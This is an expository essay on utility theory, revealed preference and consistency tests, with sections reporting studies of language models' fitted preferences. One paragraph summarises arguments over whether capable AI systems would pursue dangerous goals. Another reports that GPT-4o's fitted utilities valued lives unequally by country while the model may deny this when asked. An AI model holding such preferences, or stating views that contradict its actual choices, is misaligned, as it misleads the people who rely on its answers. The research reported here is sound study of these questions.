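To build the function for the three drinks, we set the utility of beer at 1 and cola at 0. We offer the woman either water for certain or a gamble between beer and cola, and we raise the chance of beer until she is indifferent. If that happens at 0.7, the utility of water is 0.7. By independence, if she has an even chance of water or cola, she is indifferent to our replacing the water with the gamble she thinks equally good. She would then get beer with a chance of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and cola otherwise. So she should prefer a 0.4 chance of beer, and otherwise cola, to the even chance of water or cola.

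The 0.7 only records where she became indifferent, so it doesn't explain why she likes water as much as she does. But we can use it with independence to predict what she will do when we make her a different offer, and the prediction could be wrong. The theorem's conditions therefore have content when we use them to describe behaviour. They are also the only part of the theory that can guide anyone. As the philosopher James Dreier pointed out, telling someone to maximise her expected utility gives her nothing to do. She has such a function only if she meets the conditions, and then she is already maximising it.

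Many people break the conditions. In 1953 the economist Allais described two choices. The first is between a million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of a million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and try for the five million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of the two prizes, the first choice requires u(1) to exceed 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which means that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5). The second choice requires 0.11u(1) to be less than 0.10u(5), so no utility function fits both choices.

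### One for whatever she does, nothing for the rest

A quicker way to find a utility function for someone's behaviour is to give 1 to whatever she did and 0 to everything she could have done instead. The nurse worked the shift, smoked and gave money away, so each of those gets a 1. If she had stayed in bed and kept her money, we would have given the 1s to those actions instead.

This simple form of the trick fails if she smokes on Monday and refuses a cigarette on Tuesday, because smoking would have to be worth both more and less than refusing. Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the trick always works if the value of an act can depend on everything that came before it. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that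 follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it scores 0 at least once, so any policy maximises the U defined from it. This is true of a chess champion's policy and of the policy of a machine that only waves its arm every seventh second.

We can't write down U until we know what the agent would do in every case, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do. Shah asks whether this means that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no content, and replies that his example contains no probabilities. The continuity and independence axioms are about gambles, so they don't apply to it. Only a ranking of histories remains, and we can always make one by putting the history that happened at the top.

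Shah was answering an argument about artificial intelligence. The argument was that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a strategy that some other strategy beats, so we should expect very capable machines to follow the theory. Some people concluded that such machines would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones. Shah thinks this doesn't follow, because the arm-waving machine also maximises a utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point with a creature that only twitches, but she disagrees with his conclusion. An agent that cares about the state of the world, rather than the sequence of its own movements, has a reason to stop going round in circles. Shah's objection still stands, though, because the theorem doesn't specify what the agent cares about, and we have to add that as an assumption.

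### Circularity and egoism by definition

Economists faced this objection long before anyone raised it about machines. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), Joan Robinson called utility a concept of "impregnable circularity". Utility was supposed to be the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and the evidence that goods have utility was that people want to buy them.

The charge is fair when someone infers a preference from a single purchase and then uses it to explain that purchase. It is weaker when one ranking has to cover many purchases. A thousand purchases might not fit any single ranking, so we learn something if they do, even though we inferred the ranking from them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, gives a similar reply to a modern form of the charge. Critics object that preferences, as economists define them by choice, make choices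 explain themselves and don't give the causes of choices. She thinks both objections rest on a mistaken view of explanation, and that a theory can explain by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. This seems right about the thousand purchases, provided we can tell when the buyer faced the same options again. If the options are new every time, some ranking will fit whatever the buyer chooses.

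In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticised a different use of definitions, in which a person's interests are defined so that she promotes them whatever she does. The egoist, the altruist and the political militant then all maximise their own utility, but only in what Sen calls an "enchanted world of definitions". Nobody can refute the claim that people are egoists in this sense, but it doesn't support the older claim that people seek their own advantage, which is about how they actually behave and is sometimes false.

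Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment to describe what the definition hides. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, because other people's suffering has reduced your own welfare. If it makes you no worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy gets indignant, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he then has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

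The friend is right if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But his anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it out of politeness. We can't tell which motive he had from the fact that he would have taken the small one.

Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, sets out three assumptions that economists often make together: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances, her only goal is her own welfare, and only her own goals guide her choices. Sympathy conflicts with the first assumption, and economists such as Gary Becker have dropped it without much trouble. Commitment is harder to fit in. The nurse expected to hate the shift and worked it because she had promised. One can reply that she would have felt guilty if she had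 broken her promise, so she was still serving her own welfare. Osmani reports Sen's answer that people often keep commitments because they think they ought to, whatever satisfaction they get from it. Some people surely do. To find out whether the nurse is one of them, we have to know her reasons, which we can't learn from her choice.

Manners can also make choices look inconsistent. In another of Sen's examples, which Osmani retells, a guest declines the last apple because he doesn't want to look greedy. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Many economists require that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. The guest breaks this rule, though he isn't confused. Sen's remedy is to count how an outcome came about as part of the outcome, so that taking an apple and taking the last apple are different outcomes. The guest then has a consistent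 ranking. This raises the question of individuation, which is when two outcomes count as the same.

### Maurice and his holidays

The standard case for this question comes from Broome, and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) presents it clearly. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because visiting Rome is cultured.

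His preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, where H is home, R is Rome, M is mountaineering and ≻ means "is preferred to". They form a circle, so no utility function can represent them. Yet his reasons make sense. The usual response is to split "home" into two outcomes: staying at home after turning down Rome (H₁), which is merely comfortable, and staying at home after turning down the mountains (H₂), which is comfortable and cowardly. His preferences are then H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂, which no longer form a circle and can be represented by the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1.

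This seems right about Maurice. But Filipović also describes Herb, who wants only a high return on his money and is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He looks irrational, but we can make his preferences consistent by splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen".

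The same method can make anyone's choices consistent with transitivity. Transitivity is a condition on three preferences: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. It restricts people's choices only if B is the same thing when the alternative is A as when it is C. Suppose we label every outcome with the alternative that the person turned down. Three options then become six outcomes, which she can be offered only in three pairs. No outcome belongs to more than one pair, so transitivity never applies to her choices, whatever they are. She can have further preferences, for instance between H₁ and M, but she can't act on them. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between the mountains and staying at home after turning down *Rome*, because if he stays at home, he will have turned down the mountains.

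Independence can lose its content in the same way. For the people who chose the certain million and then tried for five million, ending up with nothing is surely worse when they could have had a million for certain, so we might count it as a separate outcome. Suppose a million is worth 1, five million 1.2, ordinary nothing 0, and nothing after refusing a certain million −2. The gamble in the first choice is then worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than the certain million. In the other choice, the 10 per cent chance of five million is worth 0.12 and the 11 per cent chance of a million 0.11. Both choices now maximise expected utility. The new outcome may well describe what these people feared, but we would have found suitable numbers even if it didn't.

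### Where to stop splitting

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?*, first published in 1993, raises this problem for followers of David Hume. A Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean also believes that some patterns of preference are irrational, such as circular ones. Broome argues that she can't keep this second belief. If she allows outcomes to be split in any way, people can have "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", meaning preferences they could act on.

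Broome describes two ways to limit the splitting. We could count outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any split but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Suppose there is nothing cowardly, or bad in any other way, about choosing a quiet week at home over the mountains. Under the first rule, Maurice has only one "home" outcome, and his preferences are circular again. Under the second, he has to be indifferent between H₁ and H₂. But he ranks H₁ above Rome, Rome above the mountains and the mountains above H₂, so by transitivity he prefers H₁ to H₂. Either way, he is irrational. If staying at home really would be cowardly, he has a reason to distinguish the two outcomes, and his preferences are rational.

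Both limits imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that a Humean must either become an extreme Humean, who allows any pattern of preferences, or stop being a Humean.

The argument that people with circular preferences lose money also needs a limit on splitting options, so it can't defend transitivity without judging what is worth preferring. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. He pays a pound to exchange it for Rome, another to exchange Rome for a week at home, and a third to exchange that for the mountains. He now has the ticket he started with and is three pounds poorer. But he might say that the trip is a different one, because going to the mountains is braver when he has just given up a week at home. We can say he wasted his money only if we treat the two trips as the same, or at least as equally good.

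Broome's limits restore content to transitivity. But in his own theory, as Filipović explains, a difference between outcomes can justify a preference only if it changes how good they are, so we would need to know something about what is good before we could say which preferences are rational. Broome can accept this because he doesn't think that preferences determine what is good. It is awkward for anyone who defines a person's good as the satisfaction of her rational preferences, because they would be using the good to pick out the preferences that are supposed to define it.

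Filipović thinks the limits are also hard to apply. Suppose cowardice plays no part in Maurice's choice, and he goes to the mountains because he would feel silly staying at home and watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to go and see some. We can't tell whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome until we know whether it gives him a good reason to prefer one outcome to the other, which is what we were trying to find out. If feeling silly is enough, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred is not. Broome can fairly reply that ordinary judgments about reasons settle many cases, even if they don't settle this one, but a theory that relies on those judgments is less formal than most decision theorists wanted.

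Filipović's own solution is to stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity doesn't apply everywhere. Transitivity would apply to Herb when he invests for profit, but it need not apply to Maurice when he cares about what he has turned down. This avoids emptiness without implying that Maurice is irrational. But we would still have to decide which choices transitivity covers, and it is hard to see how we could do that without asking which differences matter.

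### Letting the agent decide what matters

We can limit the splitting without saying what people ought to care about by asking them what they do care about. Dreier proposed such a test. We ask Maurice whether he chooses the mountains over home because it matters to him that home was the alternative. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational after all. If the alternative does matter to him, he should be able to tell us that he would prefer H₁ to the mountains, if such a choice were possible.

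In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Mamou objects that this question can miss the point. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same circle as Maurice for different but equally good reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special feeling about refusing the mountains, so she may well prefer skiing to staying at home whatever else she has turned down. We would have to ask her about Rome instead. Dreier could ask everyone about every possible split, but Mamou finds it implausible that people must work through so many impossible choices to count as rational.

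Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is simpler. He argues that decision theory assumes whoever describes a choice has already included everything relevant to the agent. The theory tests her preferences under that description but doesn't test whether the description is legitimate. Once we know that Maurice cares about cowardice, we split "home". If Herb cares about nothing but his return, we don't split "Fiat", and he is irrational. Transitivity is then a real restriction on both, and we haven't told either what to value.

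This is a good reply to the charge that transitivity is always empty. It does imply that Herb is rational if he sincerely cares which company he has turned down, but a Humean can accept that, since she isn't committed to condemning strange concerns. But the defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to infer preferences from choices alone. Maurice and someone who is merely confused could make the same three choices, and we could tell which one is rational only by knowing what each of them cares about. It would also be hard to detect someone who invents a new concern to explain each choice, unless we had independent evidence of what she cared about.

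### Can economists do without the mind?

Many economists would rather not ask what people care about, an attitude Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In their view, economists and psychologists ask different questions. Economists want to predict what people will choose when prices or rules change, and to compare institutions. A utility function used for this purpose only summarises choices, so evidence about the brain can't refute it. When such economists call one policy better than another for someone, they mean only that she would choose it, and they aren't trying to make her happier.

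This position is reasonable for predicting purchases, and it suggests a modest answer to the problem of splitting. An economist can decide in advance to treat a bottle of beer as the same thing on Monday and Tuesday, then check whether people's purchases fit a single ranking. If they don't, she can test another description. Her theory can still be shown to be wrong, as long as she doesn't change the description whenever purchases conflict with it. But if "better for her" means "what she would choose", Gul and Pesendorfer have not shown, and don't claim to have shown, that people benefit from getting what they would choose.

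Critics reply that economists can't define preferences by choice even for their own purposes, because choices also depend on beliefs. When Romeo drinks poison, he gives up a life with Juliet because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts part of this criticism. Economists need some facts about the mind to say which options a person is choosing between. Romeo believes he is choosing between death and life without Juliet. Thoma argues that once we describe his options that way, we can still treat his preference as a matter of how he chooses. This works well for Romeo's case, but it also means that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone has chosen. An economist who considers how Maurice sees his options might then have to include his worry about cowardice.

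Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the approach has survived so much criticism. He lists among its critics the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) recommended a single concept of preference for all of economics. For Hausman, a preference is a comparison of options that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. On his account, people's choices result from their preferences, their beliefs and the options open to them, so we can see someone choose and still be wrong about her preferences. This answers Robinson's complaint. Sen wanted to say that people sometimes act from commitment against their preferences. Hausman counts commitments among the considerations that shape a preference, so on his account the nurse, having thought about her promise and the miserable hours ahead, preferred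 to work the shift.

This gives economists one clear meaning for "preference", and it means that claims about preferences are claims about what people think. But the nurse's preference already takes her promise into account, so it doesn't show that working the shift was good for *her*.

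## Measuring how much a preference theory rules out

Once an economist decides in advance which outcomes count as the same, some sets of purchases fit no utility function. Whether the theory is empty then becomes a question of degree. We can ask how much possible behaviour the theory rules out, and whether people behave in the ways it rules out.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper buys only apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and she buys four apples and one loaf for 9. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four loaves, again for 9. Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket for 6.

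No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits these purchases. In the first week she could have spent her 9 on two apples and five loaves, more of both goods than the second basket contains. She bought the first basket instead, so it must be worth at least as much to her as two apples and five loaves, and therefore more than the second basket. In the second week she could have bought five apples and two loaves, more of both goods than the first basket contains, so by the same reasoning the second basket must be worth more to her than the first.

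This argument assumes that more is better. Without that assumption we could give every basket the same utility, and no purchase would count against the theory.

A shopper can also contradict herself through a longer chain of purchases. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general rule. Basket x is directly revealed preferred to basket y if she bought x when y cost no more, and strictly so if y cost less. Basket x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, y is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies this axiom.

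Suppose the shopper had bought more of whatever was cheap: one apple and seven loaves in the first week, and seven apples and one loaf in the second. Each basket would have cost 15 in the other week, so she couldn't have afforded it, and GARP holds. Afriat's theorem then guarantees that some utility function fits her choices. One such function scores a basket of a apples and b loaves as the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. In the first week she could afford only baskets with 2a + b of at most 9, so nothing she could buy scored above 9, and the basket she bought scored exactly 9. The second week works the same way.

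People make mistakes, and one is enough to violate GARP. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, the largest fraction we can shrink every budget to without leaving any violations. If we shrink the first shopper's budgets from 9 to 6, the basket she turned down costs all the money she has, so she no longer passes over something cheaper. Her index is 6/9, or two thirds. Economists usually say that such a person wasted up to a third of her money. That assumes she wanted the same things throughout and made mistakes in pursuing them. If she stopped liking apples between the two weeks, she wasted nothing, but her index is still two thirds.

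### Tests that nobody can fail

Now suppose that apples and bread each cost 1 in both weeks, and that the shopper has 6 to spend in the first week and 9 in the second. If she spends her whole budget each week, she could not have afforded the second week's basket in the first week. Her choices contradict each other only if she could have afforded each basket when she bought the other, so she will pass the test whatever she buys, and we learn nothing about her from the result.

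In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating a shopper who picks at random from each budget. The more often she contradicts herself, the more powerful the test. With the budgets in the first example, if she spends all her money in the first week, she buys between 0 and 4.5 apples. She could afford that basket in the second week only if it has at least 3 apples, which happens a third of the time. She could afford her second-week basket at first-week prices only if it has at least 3 loaves, which also happens a third of the time. She contradicts herself only if both happen, which is one time in nine, so two budgets can make a weak test even if they cross.

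The game theorist Reinhard Selten combined power and fit in one measure, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. With the crossing budgets, a shopper who passes scores 1 − 8/9 = 1/9, and one who fails scores 0 − 8/9 = −8/9. With equal prices, everyone scores 1 − 1 = 0.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to household purchases from a large, nationally representative survey of Spanish consumers. They worried that good results might only mean that "almost anything goes". This worry applies to ordinary shopping data because budgets rarely cross if people's incomes change more than relative prices do. They found that using the measure can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence for the theory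 until we know how often a random shopper would pass.

### How consistent are people?

Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the budgets themselves. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran such an experiment with a large sample of the public. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue and a red account by picking a point on a budget line. The computer drew the lines at random so that they often crossed.

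People's consistency varied a great deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues reported that men scored higher than women, the young higher than the old, and people with high incomes or more education higher than those with less. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This link hardly changed when they also accounted for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results. The score is therefore related to something about people outside the laboratory, which would not be possible if the theory were empty. But this doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, or that consistent people want things that are good for them.

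Dembo and colleagues gave 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA a harder task. In each of 50 rounds, a student bought tokens in three accounts at varying prices. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. A student who put everything into the first account every time would satisfy GARP. But whenever the first account was not the cheapest, she could have had the same chance of more tokens by buying in a cheaper one. Economists call such a choice a violation of dominance, and nearly all regard it as a mistake.

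Dembo and colleagues therefore computed three efficiency indices for each student. The first is the ordinary index, and the second allows only utility functions that respect dominance. The third allows only functions of the expected-utility form, which averages the utilities of the possible payouts, weighted by their probabilities.

| What the choices have to fit | Students with a perfect score | Students scoring above 0.95 |
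|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that also respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| One with the expected-utility form | 0% | 16.1% |

Each further requirement excludes more behaviour and leaves fewer students who fit. Giving up transitivity wouldn't recover the lost students here, because every student who violated GARP did so with at least one pair of baskets, like the shopper with the apples, and not only in longer circles. A theory that allows circular preferences cannot explain such pairs.

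People who meet the third requirement can still choose very differently. Among the students whose choices roughly fitted expected utility, one divided her tokens equally between the accounts whatever they cost, another bought only the cheapest, and a third spent about the same amount on each account. The theory rules out many patterns of choice but allows different attitudes to risk.

### What the Allais choices cost

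The Allais choices show how adding an axiom can make a preference theory rule out more choices but fit behaviour less well. Many people take a million when it is certain but try for five million when both options are long shots. A person can answer the two questions in four ways. Completeness and transitivity exclude none of them, because no option appears in both choices, so her answers can't form a cycle. Independence excludes two, including the common pattern, because it requires her to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

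Independence rules out the popular pair of answers. Its score on Selten's measure is the share of people whose answers conform to it, minus one half. If fewer than half conform, it scores lower than a theory that rules out nothing.

But Allais picked his gambles to expose violations of this one axiom, independence. Over the wider range of choices that Dembo and colleagues offered, independence accounted for much less of the departure from expected utility. For 85 per cent of their students, the fall from a perfect score to the dominance score was greater than the further fall to the expected-utility score, which averaged only about 0.02. To check that the test could detect violations of independence, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who choose at random but always respect dominance. With two accounts, more than 80 per cent of these simulated people scored above 0.9 on expected utility,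 but with three accounts only about 20 per cent did. So the three-account test can detect violations, and most of the students' failures came from something more basic than independence. The theories that economists invented to accommodate Allais mostly keep transitivity and dominance, so they don't account for these failures either.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

The best known of those theories is prospect theory, on which people treat a chance of p as if it were some other number, w(p). *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) examines a version in which the utility of z pounds is z^α and w(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ). The parameters α, γ and η can differ from one group of people to another. If α and η are 1 and γ is ½, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of ¼ and a 90 per cent chance a weight of ¾. A person with these parameters values a 10 per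 cent chance of winning £100 at £25 and a 90 per cent chance at £75, so she overvalues long shots and undervalues near certainties.

If γ and η are both 1, w(p) equals p and the model is a simple form of expected utility. It cannot describe her, because it makes every chance of £100 worth more than its average payout if α is above 1, and less if α is below 1.

Selten's measure does not work well for such formulas. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the predictions of a formula with three parameters form a thin surface within the space of possible data, so the share of possible data that it fits exactly is zero. Every such theory then looks as restrictive as possible, even one that can closely fit almost any data. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how closely a theory fits real data, and then how closely it fits invented data.

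*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compares a theory's predictions of real data with the best predictions anyone could make from the same information. A theory's completeness is its improvement on a naive prediction, divided by the largest improvement possible. The data came from an experiment in which people named the sure amount they thought as good as a gamble, for 25 gambles with two prizes each. The naive prediction, the gamble's average payout, had an error of 98.32, and prospect theory had an error of 63.75. The lowest achievable error was 61.87 rather than zero, because people gave different answers to the same gamble. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87), or 0.95.

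To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 sets of answers that were random, except that each sure amount lay between the two prizes and better gambles never got lower amounts. They fitted the theory to each set and divided its error by the error of the naive prediction. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios, so a theory that can fit anything scores 0.

| Theory (parameters left free) | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
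|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (α) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory (α, γ) | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory (γ, η) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory (α, γ, η) | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The top and bottom rows look like the two sides of the dilemma. Expected utility excludes a lot and fits badly, while full prospect theory fits very well but would also have fitted most answers that nobody gave. The middle rows show that a better fit doesn't always mean excluding less, since the version with γ and η both fits better and excludes more than the version with α and γ. Expected utility fits badly partly because of the formula z^α, and a more flexible utility function would fit better and exclude less. The figures also depend on the gambles. For example, full prospect theory scored 0.50 for restrictiveness on gambles with three prizes.

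Einsiedler argues that these comparisons leave out part of what researchers claim. Someone who holds prospect theory thinks, from earlier experiments, that γ is well below 1 for most people. Einsiedler therefore drew the parameters from published estimates, without fitting anything to the new data. These estimates excluded most of the behaviour that the formulas allow. With parameters drawn this way, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its completeness and expected utility 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, also designed to accommodate Allais, kept only 3 per cent. The trade-off between fit and content disappeared, because prospect theory now excluded about as much as disappointment aversion and predicted far better.

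This is a good answer to the charge that a preference theory must be either false or empty when we use it to explain behaviour. It also shows that most of the theory's content comes from findings about how people usually treat risk, and only a little from the claim that they have a utility function of a certain form.

### Language models as choosers

Researchers have run the same kinds of test, including budget tests, on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had average efficiency indices above 0.997 in choices about risk, time, sharing and food, higher than people score in similar experiments. But these tests involved only two goods and rather few budgets. A later study found that the models satisfied GARP much less often when told to play a role, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

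*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four language models scored significantly higher on consistency indices than simulated random agents, so easy budgets alone do not explain the models' consistency. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the wording, the model, its version and the subject.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model picked each outcome. The utilities they fitted to these counts describe the model's own choices, unlike the scores that developers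 fit to people's comparisons to train a model.

Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², with the variance allowing for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are ½, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

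In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce circles a quarter of the time, because three pairs can come out in eight ways and two of those are circles. The fitted utilities also predicted comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues had held back, and the predictions were better for larger models.

A good fit of this kind excludes random answers, circular preferences, and preferences that depend on which alternative is on offer. It doesn't exclude any particular ranking, however strange. A program that always picked the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would never produce circular preferences, and we could fit its choices perfectly, but few people would say it valued anything. So we need further evidence before we treat a model's utilities as its values.

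Mazeika and colleagues tested the models by asking them to compare gambles. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The alphabetical program would fail this test. The researchers also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. By this calculation, GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States the same as one in Japan, although the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. We can't tell from the fit alone whether to trust the calculation or the denial.

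### Unstable answers

Averaging over both orders hides some instability. A model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time, and the method would record it as indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this bias from indifference. Researchers can read the probability of each label directly from the model, and an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each label half the probability every time.

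Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time. They made small changes to the format, reversing the order of the answer options and asking for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when indifference is an allowed answer.

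This is a serious objection to reading a forced choice as a strong preference, because the format rules out the answer the model might otherwise give. It does less to explain why the models show so few circular preferences. If they had chosen at random whenever they were indifferent, they would have produced many more. Something makes their forced answers consistent with one another, even if it is only a slight leaning towards some options.

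The instability is greatest on moral questions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study that asked models whether to sacrifice one person to save several. When the author changed the prompt in ways meant to leave the question the same, the share of answers favouring the sacrifice shifted by 69 to 100 percentage points. The author adds that no version of the prompt is neutral, so we can't just keep the best one and discard the others.

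In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a model's answers reflect a single ranking. They asked seven openly available models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In the last task, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. They found that such cycles were too common to be noise around one ranking, even when they kept the wording and the order fixed.

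Their statistical test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, but the method of Mazeika and colleagues does not. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the third is noisy, with a variance of 10. The model will always pick the first over the second, but will pick the first over the third only about 74 per cent of the time. These choices fail the test even though they come from a single ranking. But neither method allows a circle of majority choices like the one about the athlete, so such circles count against both.

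Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, using one for each answer. If it uses A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B a third of the time each, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. Its majority choices then form a cycle, even though each ranking is transitive. This theory is weaker than a single utility function, but it still rules some behaviour out. No ranking agrees with all three steps of a cycle, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. A model that always chose in a cycle would bring the sum to 3 and refute the theory. The mixture also often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did, which flexibility alone would not guarantee.

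It is less clear that the rankings are values. On the car dilemmas, only one ranking was needed to describe the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, compared with nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and about two and a half for answers pooled from many people. But nearly five were also needed for OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of American cities, where there is only one correct ranking. Several rankings may therefore reflect confusion as well as conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues also found that the method became less reliable at five rankings when they tried it on artificial data.

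The fitted utilities should also predict what a model will do when it isn't asked to choose between A and B. Mazeika and colleagues put open questions to their models, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict a large share of the answers. Predicting what models do is a harder test than predicting what they say. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they carried out tasks.

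## Which preferences count towards a person's good

A person can pass every consistency test and still prefer things that are bad for her, because the tests only compare her choices with one another. A preference-satisfaction account adds the claim that she benefits from getting what she prefers. Philosophers debating this claim mostly speak of desires, but we can treat a desire for something as a preference that it happen rather than not.

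### Counting every preference

On the unrestricted version of the account, a person benefits whenever something she wants comes about, and she benefits more if she wanted it more. She need not know that it has come about, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Derek Parfit raised the standard objection in 1984. Suppose you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. He does, but you never see him again or hear of it. The unrestricted account implies that his recovery makes your life go better, which is hard to believe.

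The nurse's gift is a similar case. The account also implies that she benefited from the shift and the cigarettes, since she preferred them to the alternatives. The account seems too broad as a theory of welfare.

In 1980 Mark Overvold argued that the account makes self-sacrifice impossible. To sacrifice herself, a person must act voluntarily, know what she is doing, and do something that is not best for her. But if she acts voluntarily, she does what she most prefers, and if she also knows the facts, the account implies that this is best for her. So her act cannot be self-sacrifice, however much she gives up for others.

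Overvold's argument assumes that the best outcome for a person is the one she most prefers. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes how to avoid the argument by adding up all the satisfied desires in the person's life and subtracting the frustrated ones. Suppose you save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto yourself. You get the outcome you prefer, but you lose every satisfaction the rest of your life would have brought, so you have made yourself worse off.

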